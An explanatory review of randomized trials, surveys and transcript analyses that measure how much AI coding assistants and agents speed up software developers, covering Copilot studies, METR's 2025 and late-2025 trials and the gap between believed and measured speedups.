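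*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found that, across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. *Management Science* has since published the paper with the same estimate.

The 26% isn't a simple difference between the groups, because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders the following February to raise the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore scaled the difference in output up by the difference in use:

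$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share using Copilot}}$$

Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who had been offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others. The reported effect on users was 22%, which implies that the share using Copilot was on average only about 18 percentage points higher in the group with the offer. The 22% estimate assumes that the offer affected output only through use of the tool. Scaling up the 3.9% difference to get this estimate also magnifies the noise, and the standard error is 22 percentage points. The main analysis is more precise because it gives more weight to periods when the groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

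Results varied between the companies:

| Company | Developers analyzed | Change in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 points | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 points | 6% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. Cui and colleagues combined the three estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error, so imprecise estimates count for little. The manufacturer supplied most of the developers, but its estimate received only 6% of the weight because everyone there got access within about six weeks. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

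Accenture also abandoned an earlier experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Copilot users in that experiment completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, but the standard error of 37 points makes this very weak evidence. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved pull requests about 10% more often when the developer used Copilot. At Accenture, Copilot users compiled their code almost twice as often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded, perhaps because they accepted suggestions and then checked whether the code worked.

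*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2025) combined a much smaller randomized workplace trial of AI coding tools with surveys and a three-week diary study. According to Borg and colleagues, automatic activity records for the trial's 51 developers showed no statistically significant effects, although many of the estimates were medium to large. With so few people, the result is compatible with both a useful gain and no gain.

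### Who gains most

Cui and colleagues report larger gains for less experienced developers. At Microsoft, developers with below-median time at the company completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and those with longer tenure completed 13% more. The estimates by job level are 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors. Neither gap is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13). There is clearer evidence that newer employees were keener on the tool. By the end, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving colleagues.

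Two experiments using programming exercises suggest that less experienced or less proficient programmers benefit more from AI assistance. Peng and colleagues estimated larger gains for programmers with fewer years of experience, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Borg and colleagues describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants. Copilot users completed the exercises 42% faster, and people less proficient in Python benefited most.

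Google's trial doesn't fit this pattern. Paradis and colleagues expected senior engineers to gain more from AI, and the estimated difference was in that direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

These studies' findings may conflict partly because "experience" means different things in them. Senior engineers in Google's trial had years of practice but had never seen the code. Long-serving Microsoft developers were probably working on familiar code, and METR's developers had both long careers and years on the same project. If AI helps mainly by supplying knowledge developers lack, familiarity with the code should reduce the benefit more than general skill does. The results fit this explanation, but none of the trials was designed to test it.

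Beginners may also learn less when they use AI, an effect that measuring only time would not detect. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior developers completed exercises with a Python library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz about the library afterward, they averaged 50%, while those who had worked without AI averaged 67%.

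### Coding agents

None of these trials tested the agents that developers use in 2026. According to the literature review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), earlier productivity studies examined autocomplete or chat. Randomized results for agents are still hard to find outside METR's work. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes an experiment in which 20 experienced Copilot users solved tasks with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands, in random order. Because the experiment compared two AI tools, it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

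A far larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), took place in August 2026, but its registry entry doesn't yet include results. Bennett and colleagues randomized 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India and expected about 5,000 to attend. They assigned one group to work without AI, one to use Copilot with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, and one to have access to the stronger Sonnet and Opus models as well. Each participant had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks in an application whose code has never been public.

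The design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier exercises. Participants see how many tests their code passes but not the tests themselves, so they can't write code just to satisfy them. One block gives participants a precise specification, while the other requires them to work out the requirements from an interview with a colleague who isn't a programmer. The researchers also have the models attempt every task alone, which will show how much people add.

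The study's result won't estimate AI's average effect on programming, because the researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the written specification. This makes sense for studying what people contribute, but it excludes the tasks where AI saves the most time.

### Why METR's developers got a different result

METR's developers chose work from their own projects, while Peng's freelancers and Google's engineers did exercises with clear instructions. A written exercise has to include everything a stranger needs to know, which an AI model can also use. Real tasks often depend on things nobody has written down. But this can't fully explain the different results, because the developers Cui and colleagues studied were also doing their ordinary work.

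Familiarity with the code probably matters more. The freelancers started with little more than skeleton code, and the Google engineers knew their tools but not the code they had to change. Both groups had to spend time getting oriented, and AI could shorten that time. METR's developers could mostly skip this step because they already knew their code. The smaller estimated gains for Microsoft's longer-serving developers fit this explanation, although those estimates are noisy and still positive.

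The trials also set different standards for finished work. Peng and colleagues stopped the clock at the first version that passed 12 tests and paid more for speed, so participants had no reason to tidy their code. METR's developers worked until their changes were ready to merge. At Google, 18 extra minutes of cleanup per task would cancel the gain, which is plausible. But the freelancers who used Copilot in Peng's trial would have needed an extra hour and a half each, which is hard to believe for a toy web server. Extra cleanup may therefore erase some of the measured speedups, but probably not the largest one.

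Copilot in 2022 was much less capable than the models METR's developers used in 2025, yet the trials with older tools found speedups. If model quality were the deciding factor, the results should have been reversed. One possible explanation is that a developer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second or two, whereas a bad answer from an agent wastes the time spent writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result. Agents can also save far more time when they succeed.

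Who ran the trials may also matter. Peng and several coauthors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Google tested its own tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, covers no independent randomized trial earlier than METR's. Random assignment keeps a company's interests from biasing the comparison, but those interests can still influence which task is tested and whether the results are published. However, Cui and colleagues did report the unfavorable experiment at Accenture, and Paradis and colleagues reported that their result lost statistical significance.

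The trials differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. Measuring that would take a trial that varied one factor and held the others fixed, for example by giving the same tasks to a project's maintainers and to newcomers.

### Time on a fixed task and counts of finished work

The 26% from the three companies and METR's 19% measure different things. METR measured how long developers took to complete set tasks, while Cui and colleagues counted pull requests per week. AI can change how much work goes into each pull request.

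Suppose a developer spends four hours fixing the same bug in two related functions. The developer could submit both fixes in one pull request or submit each separately. A trial that counts pull requests would show a 100% gain from submitting them separately, even though a timed trial would show no change.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of pull requests, $W$ the total work done and $s$ the average amount of work in each. Then $N = W/s$, and comparing weeks with AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0) gives

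$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \frac{W_1}{W_0} \times \frac{s_0}{s_1}.$$

If pull requests stay the same size, 26% more of them means 26% more work done, or about 21% less time for each. That happens to match Google's estimate. But if pull requests become 21% smaller, the same 26% increase means no extra work done. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the tool may make pull requests smaller.

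Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request is fairly stable within a company because teams have conventions about it. This is plausible for autocomplete, which gives developers little reason to divide their work differently. Commits rose by only 14%, less than pull requests did, as we would expect if pull requests had become somewhat smaller, but both estimates are too noisy to tell. Counts can also miss real gains if developers use the time they save for design work or helping colleagues, or if they put more into each pull request.

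Lines of code are an even less reliable measure. In the first phase of the study by Borg and colleagues, everyone built the same feature. Solutions written with AI added an average of 643 lines, about three times the 216 added without it, but their median was lower, at 123 lines compared with 166. A few very large submissions raised the AI average. The largest added 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them comments, tests and a large design library.

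Agents worsen this problem because they can produce whole pull requests with little human effort. So growth in the number of commits or releases since 2025 is weak evidence of how much faster people work.

### The trials side by side

The table gives only randomized comparisons. METR's trial is included for reference.

| Trial | Tool | People and work | Result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
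| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 95 freelancers, toy web server | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three Google features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
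| Borg and colleagues, second phase | Various assistants, used only by the first author of the code, 2024 | 75 developers extending someone else's code | 37 minutes less for the next developer | 90 minutes less to 38 more |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant | 52 mostly junior developers, unfamiliar library | About two minutes less; lower quiz scores | Time difference not significant |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude models, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, own projects | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |

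The rows measure different outcomes, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reached the same conclusion about the wider literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They systematically reviewed 45 papers, including experiments, surveys and observational studies, and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. The typical paper used five. Even "task completion time" could mean a stopwatch reading, a percentage estimate or an answer on an agreement scale. The reviewers therefore recorded only whether each result was positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

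Of 167 results from studies that explicitly examined productivity, 63.5% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral. The share of positive results was 71% for measures based on people's perceptions and 55% for objective measures. It was 81% when authors described a general tendency and 54% when they ran a statistical test.

These percentages summarize reported results, not the chance that AI will help a given developer. A paper with many measures counts many times, and a large effect counts the same as a small one. The reviewers coded the direction of statistical tests by significance, so a trial too small to detect a real gain can add to the neutral results. They found that junior developers tend to benefit more, while results for senior developers range from gains to declines. Wittig and colleagues conclude that AI assistants can raise productivity, but the evidence doesn't support a general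 answer for all developers and tasks.

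## Believed speedup and measured speedup

Believed speedup is the change in working time that people think AI causes. It can be a forecast or a judgment made afterward, by the people doing the work or by outsiders. In METR's early-2025 trial, all of these estimates were that AI reduced working time, but the trial measured an increase. Much of the evidence on newer tools consists of workers' own estimates, so the size and cause of that error matter.

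### What developers and experts expected

Becker and colleagues had developers forecast AI's effect on each task before random assignment, and the forecasts came to 24% less time with AI. In an exit survey after the study, developers answered a single question about all the tasks together. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast and 1 if it had made no difference. Weighted by the number of tasks each developer completed, the answers came to 20% less time.

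The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They read a description of the trial, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time developers took by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. No machine learning expert predicted a slowdown, but at least one economist did, predicting that developers would take 82% more time.

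### The size of the gap

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers' answers after the study imply that it takes 80 minutes with AI, but the trial's estimate is 119. The ratio is

$$\frac{1.19}{0.80} \approx 1.5,$$

so the AI-allowed tasks took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed, relative to working without AI. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the developers' forecasts and 1.9 for the experts'. At the ends of the measured slowdown's confidence interval, the ratio for the developers' later estimate would be 1.3 or 1.7.

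The developers knew how long the AI-allowed tasks had taken, since their reported times matched the screen recordings. But they overestimated how long the same work would have taken without AI. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI, their estimate implies 149 minutes without it, while the trial's results imply 100.

The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer, both with AI and without it (correlations of 0.64 and 0.59 between forecast and actual time). They were much too optimistic about AI overall, but they had some idea of where it would help. On tasks where they forecast savings of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, and the less they expected from AI, the larger the slowdown.

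### Why experience didn't correct the belief

Most of the developers' error existed before they started. They forecast that the tasks would take 24% less time with AI, but the tasks took 19% more, a difference of 43 percentage points. Doing the work moved their estimate only 4 points closer to the measured result. The experts made a larger error without doing any of the tasks. How it feels to use AI can therefore explain why the developers kept their belief, but not how they formed it.

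Developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One told METR that working with AI felt like less effort, and another said they hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference in effort. Developers were supposed to rate each task's effort from 1 to 5, which could help test this idea. However, Becker and colleagues rely on these mixed comments and most developers' continued use of Cursor when they discuss it.

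Developers may also have overlooked the time they spent waiting for AI. But if they had forgotten all of it, they would still have remembered a slowdown of about 14%, not a 20% saving. If they had also forgotten the time they spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output, they would have remembered a slowdown of about 4%. Overlooked time could explain perhaps a third of the gap.

A simpler explanation is that developers never saw the same task done both ways. They could compare tasks done with AI to tasks done without it, but task times vary so much that 15 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. The trial's standard error was about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale with 246 tasks, so for one developer with 15 tasks it would be roughly 0.32. The difference between the believed 20% saving and the measured 19% slowdown is 0.40 on that scale, or about 1.2 standard errors. Even a developer who kept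 perfect records could easily have missed it. This explains how developers could stay optimistic after dozens of hours of contrary experience, but not why their errors favored AI.

### A survey of technical workers in 2026

METR published a much larger study of beliefs in May 2026. Between February and April, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

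The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of the work, including how many copies of the respondent working without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected them to be lower than the answers about speed, because people use AI for extra tasks that would take a long time by hand but matter little.

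METR screened for careless answers by scoring respondents on contradictions, such as reporting a gain on one question and a loss on another. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents and found moderate correlations between the value measures. However, two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't.

Consistency is also a weak test of accuracy, because someone who always overestimates the speedup from AI by the same factor would pass. The developers in the 2025 trial were consistent, since their forecasts nearly matched their later estimates.

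Respondents' estimates of past gains raise a similar concern. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when most of the trial's work took place. The trial's developers believed the tools made them 1.25 to 1.3 times as fast, but METR measured 0.84 times, a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so its respondents may have been right about themselves. Still, a year of hindsight apparently didn't make people more skeptical of early-2025 tools.

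METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the overestimate from the trial and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. They may also do work where AI helps less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, whose descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge. This shows that some extreme answers are wrong, but METR chose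 the cases for being extreme, so they reveal little about the median.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey.

### Estimates from agent transcripts

In February 2026, METR published an attempt to estimate time savings without relying on users' overall impressions. Its author analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January and divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time people spent on it.

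The author measured the time spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. GPT-5 estimated the time without AI by reading shortened transcripts and judging how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output. It had instructions to exclude failed and abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents.

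The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times across the seven people. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Working on several things in parallel may well raise the savings, but a sample of seven is too small to establish that.

The author calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much AI raised productivity, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In a check of eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work the staff member wouldn't have done by hand. People also choose tasks where they expect agents to do well, and they do much of their other work without agents. For example, someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half gets 2.5 days' work done in a day.

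GPT-5 also tended to overestimate how long the work would take without AI. The author compared its estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, but too high in most cases. Staff often know their own code better than a generic experienced engineer would. The recorded time spent may also be too low, since reading an agent's output for half an hour without typing adds little to the count.

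The bound is soft because someone could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, for example by using a chatbot for other work. The author considers this unlikely for these seven people.

When several staff members estimated their own time savings at the end of the day, all their answers were below the figure based on GPT-5's estimates. They worked for the organization that had run the 2025 trial, which may have made them more cautious. Neither the self-reports nor the GPT-5 figure comes from a randomized comparison, so the analysis can't show which is more accurate.

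### Speedups reported inside AI companies

AI companies ask their own staff similar questions. In one survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and gaining 50% in productivity. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, gave a much larger figure. Technical staff estimated how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean was about 4x. According to METR's survey report, this was a Slack poll of 130 people, while the polls for the two previous Opus models had fewer than 20 respondents each.

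Anthropic took the fourfold figure seriously but estimated that its overall research progress had less than doubled, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

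Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the survey question. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed. The second claim is much stronger, and the essay's guess for the true figure in that sense is about 1.55.

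The author uses a rough model to show what a true fourfold speedup would imply. If $L$ is the factor by which AI speeds up staff, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the rate of AI progress is multiplied by

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The exponent accounts for faster staff still sharing the same computing power. The last term covers progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold speedup gives $P \approx 1.75$, and doubling the rate of progress requires a speedup of about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or a speedup of about 40. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions about how research works, or the survey's "4 times" may not measure $L$.

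### Whether the 2025 error applies to 2026 reports

There are good reasons to discount self-reported speedups. METR knows of only one study that measured both belief and performance for the same people and outcome, its own 2025 trial, and participants' estimates were far too high. Experience failed to correct them mainly because people didn't see the same task done without AI, and they still don't. The problem may be worse now, because someone who hasn't written much code by hand for a year has little recent experience to compare with. The inflated claims that METR and Anthropic found when they checked individual cases also suggest that people still overestimate. Employees of AI companies may have an additional bias, since they are judging their own product.

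It is much less clear how large the discount should be. We could assume that people still underestimate the time AI-assisted work takes, relative to work without AI, by a factor of 1.5. Or we could add the 39 percentage points between the believed 20% saving and the measured 19% slowdown. Both rules reproduce the 2025 result exactly, but they give very different answers for 2026:

| Self-reported speed | Corrected by a factor of 1.5 | Corrected by 39 points |
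|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 times (METR's 2026 survey) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff on Mythos Preview) | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The second rule can't be right for large effects, because it would give a speedup of only 2.6 times even if AI reduced the time for a task to nothing. But there is no particular reason to trust the first rule either, since both extrapolate from 16 people using early-2025 tools.

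Large effects may also be easier to judge. Developers can mistake a 19% slowdown for a 20% saving, but when an agent finishes a week's work in an afternoon, they are less likely to be wrong about whether it helped. They could still be wrong about whether it made them three times as fast or ten. People who know about the 2025 result may already have lowered their estimates, as METR's staff perhaps did, so applying the full discount would correct those estimates twice.

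Surveys also tend to report larger gains than field experiments, but this comparison is partly misleading. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI was considerably better.

Evidence from outside the surveys suggests that some large speedups are real. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used data on models, computing power and staffing as well as employee surveys and interviews. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's central estimates to imply that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In the Redwood model, that would take a staff speedup of about 3.7 times, close to the figure that looked implausible in April. But Anthropic had newer models by November, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. Exponents described in the essay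 as somewhat plausible give staff speedups anywhere from 2.8 to 11 times. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

AI companies don't always exaggerate their speedups in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who discounted the public statement by a fixed amount to correct for exaggeration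 would have moved further from METR's view.

Forecasters therefore have to weigh the evidence case by case. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, describes how its member Daniel Kokotajlo settled on a coding speedup of 2 times. He treated 1.04, from METR's later work, as roughly a lower bound and also considered Anthropic's figure of 4 and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole. This approach is reasonable, but it is still a judgment. A better correction would require new trials that record both the speedup people believe they get from current agents and their measured performance.

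## The late-2025 trial and the loss of the comparison group

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to repeat its earlier 2025 trial with newer tools. By February 2026, it had decided that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

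As in the first trial, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on tasks from developers' own open-source projects. METR (2026) has data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Participants had access to the AI tools of late 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

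### Results for returning and new developers

| Group | Developers | Time change with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Neither of the new estimates establishes a speedup, because both intervals include zero. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in six for the returning developers and one time in two for the new ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger TFD (2026), gives a 6% speedup for the whole sample. Weighting METR's two estimates by their precision gives the same figure, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more,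 which also includes zero.

The two groups don't clearly differ from each other either. *Vibe Coding* conjectures that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature projects. Contrary to the conjecture, the new recruits had more of the small, new projects but a smaller estimated gain, though the difference is only about one standard error.

There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. The two estimates, 19% more time with AI and 18% less, are about 2.3 standard errors apart on the logarithmic scale, if we treat the trials as independent. But this compares all 16 developers in the first trial with the ten who chose to return, who were paid less and worked on different tasks the second time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that even if the tools hadn't improved, a repeat of the first trial could plausibly have found anything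 from developers working 2.4 times as fast with AI to developers taking 2.8 times as long.

### Two misreadings

The second trial estimated a speedup for the original developers, but some readers took it to confirm the earlier slowdown. *Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for these developers as "essentially unchanged", and lists the first result as −19% and the second as −18%. METR reports changes in time, so the first result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer, and the second was −18%, meaning that they took less time. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" probably added to the confusion.

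*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that mistakenly claimed the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure applies only to the ten returning developers, its confidence interval includes a slowdown, and METR doesn't consider it reliable.

### Developers and tasks that stayed out

METR's main concern is selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

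Both kinds of selection probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts six of them to 57 minutes and the other four to 20. All ten would take 600 minutes without AI and 422 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial covers only the other six and measures a saving of 5%. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample corrects this.

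In general, if $w$ is the share of working time (measured without AI) that goes to withheld tasks, the true saving is

$$s = (1-w)\,s_{\text{in}} + w\,s_{\text{out}},$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the saving on tasks in the trial and $s_{\text{out}}$ the saving on those left out. Going from 20 hours to two is a saving of 90%. If tasks like that made up a tenth of developers' work and AI saved 6% on the rest, the true saving would be 14%. If they made up a quarter, it would be 27%. This assumes that developers would otherwise have done these tasks by hand, which isn't always true of a 20-hour task.

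The real value of $w$ is unknown. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not of tasks. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of both, which limits the bias, but the missing minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

The direction of the bias also depends on whether developers know where AI helps. In the first trial, they greatly overestimated its overall effect, but AI did better on the tasks where they expected it to do best. So developers in the late-2025 trial probably withheld tasks with above-average savings, even if those savings were smaller than they thought.

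Lower pay probably made selection worse, because it gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. It doesn't bias the comparison directly, since METR paid the same rate whether or not developers used AI. METR considers higher expectations of AI the main cause of the selection, but pay and tools changed at the same time, so comparing the two trials can't show how much each contributed.

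### Unfinished tasks and uneven quality

When developers withhold tasks before random assignment, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but dropping tasks after assignment can make it unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was disallowed.

If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, AI would look less helpful than it is. Adjusting for forecasts wouldn't fix this, because developers made the forecasts before they discovered the difficulties. If they dropped tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the trial would mostly lose precision.

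Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The trial understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, because it counted the extra time but not the extra tests. It overstates the benefit if they settled for worse code when they used AI.

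### Timing work with several agents

Agents also make it unclear what "time spent on a task" means. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task still takes an hour from start to finish, so by that measure AI saved no time. But the developer spent only 20 minutes working on it, a saving of 40 minutes, or 67%.

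METR asked developers how much time they spent, but some found this hard to report because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Reports closer to start-to-finish time make AI look less useful, while reports of active time can make it look too useful because switching between tasks takes time that developers may not count toward either one.

Randomizing by task adds another problem, because using AI on one task can slow down work on another. The developer might spend those 40 minutes on a task where AI isn't allowed, and the agent's interruptions would then slow that task down. Researchers could avoid dividing up the hour by measuring everything a developer finishes in a day, but they would then have to randomize days or people instead of tasks.

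METR judged this problem less severe than selection in the late-2025 data, but its *Progress Report* (2026) lists both as reasons this kind of trial has become unreliable.

### Why METR still thinks AI helped

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It also believes, partly from conversations with participants, that the tools were helping more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The *Progress Report* puts this more strongly, saying the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models.

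It is reasonable to argue that selection makes the estimates a lower bound on AI's benefit, but that argument addresses only bias. The estimates are also noisy, so even if selection made AI look less useful than it is, the data can't rule out a small slowdown on the tasks in the trial.

Developers' refusal to work without AI is better evidence than their opinions, because they give up money by turning down the study. But it shows only that they prefer working with AI. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had apparently slowed them down, so the preference doesn't show that AI makes them faster. A speedup by late 2025 is likely, but the trial provides little information about its size, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" on how much the effect had grown.

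### Variation between tasks and developers

If AI helped equally with every task, withholding some tasks wouldn't change the result. The size of the selection effect therefore depends on how much AI's effect varies from task to task, which TFD tried to estimate.

On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, TFD estimates a speedup of 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The direction fits METR's explanation, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation because it gave a larger difference, so the gap may be exaggerated. This is also partly a comparison of long tasks with short ones, since AI can save an hour only on tasks that would otherwise take longer than that. The highest estimate for any one developer is a 25% speedup. TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty of these figures.

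TFD also makes a rough correction for selection. The correction assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that AI helps more with the missing half, by the difference between the 12% and the 5%. One calculation starts from the whole sample, and another starts from the developer with the highest estimate. Their average is a speedup of about 20%.

TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor large speedups and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. It assumes that half the sample is missing, which seems too high because many developers withheld only some of their tasks. But the correction could also be too small, because TFD estimates the missing gains from tasks developers were willing to do without AI. That would miss savings like the 18 hours one developer expected.

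### Redesigning the trial

METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. More people might accept a few days without AI than several months, and closer supervision could leave fewer tasks unfinished. But as AI gets more useful, developers will probably want more money to give it up. Short trials also favor small tasks and leave little time to learn new ways of working.

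Giving all developers a fixed task stops them from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but it loses what was new about METR's first trial, which let experts choose work from projects they knew well. Developers can also still refuse to take part, or quit when they learn they can't use AI.

METR could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason to stay away, since they might have to do all of their work without AI. The results would also be less precise. Suppose $N$ developers each do $m$ tasks, and let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance between developers and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance between one developer's tasks. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the variance of the estimated effect is

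$$\frac{4\sigma_t^2}{Nm} \;\text{ when randomizing tasks,}\qquad \frac{4}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{m}\right) \;\text{ when randomizing people.}$$

Giving each person more tasks reduces the first variance toward zero, but it can't reduce the $\sigma_d^2$ part of the second. Only recruiting more people can do that, and recruitment has become difficult.

### Later results

In July 2026, METR (2026) still said that an experiment comparing work with and without AI would be hard to organize but could be very informative. Its November assessment of Anthropic had no randomized comparison.

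METR's fixed-task pilot randomizes people but has no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working by hand. METR found that participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same number of active hours, so the researchers didn't need time reports for each task. However, the result covers only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

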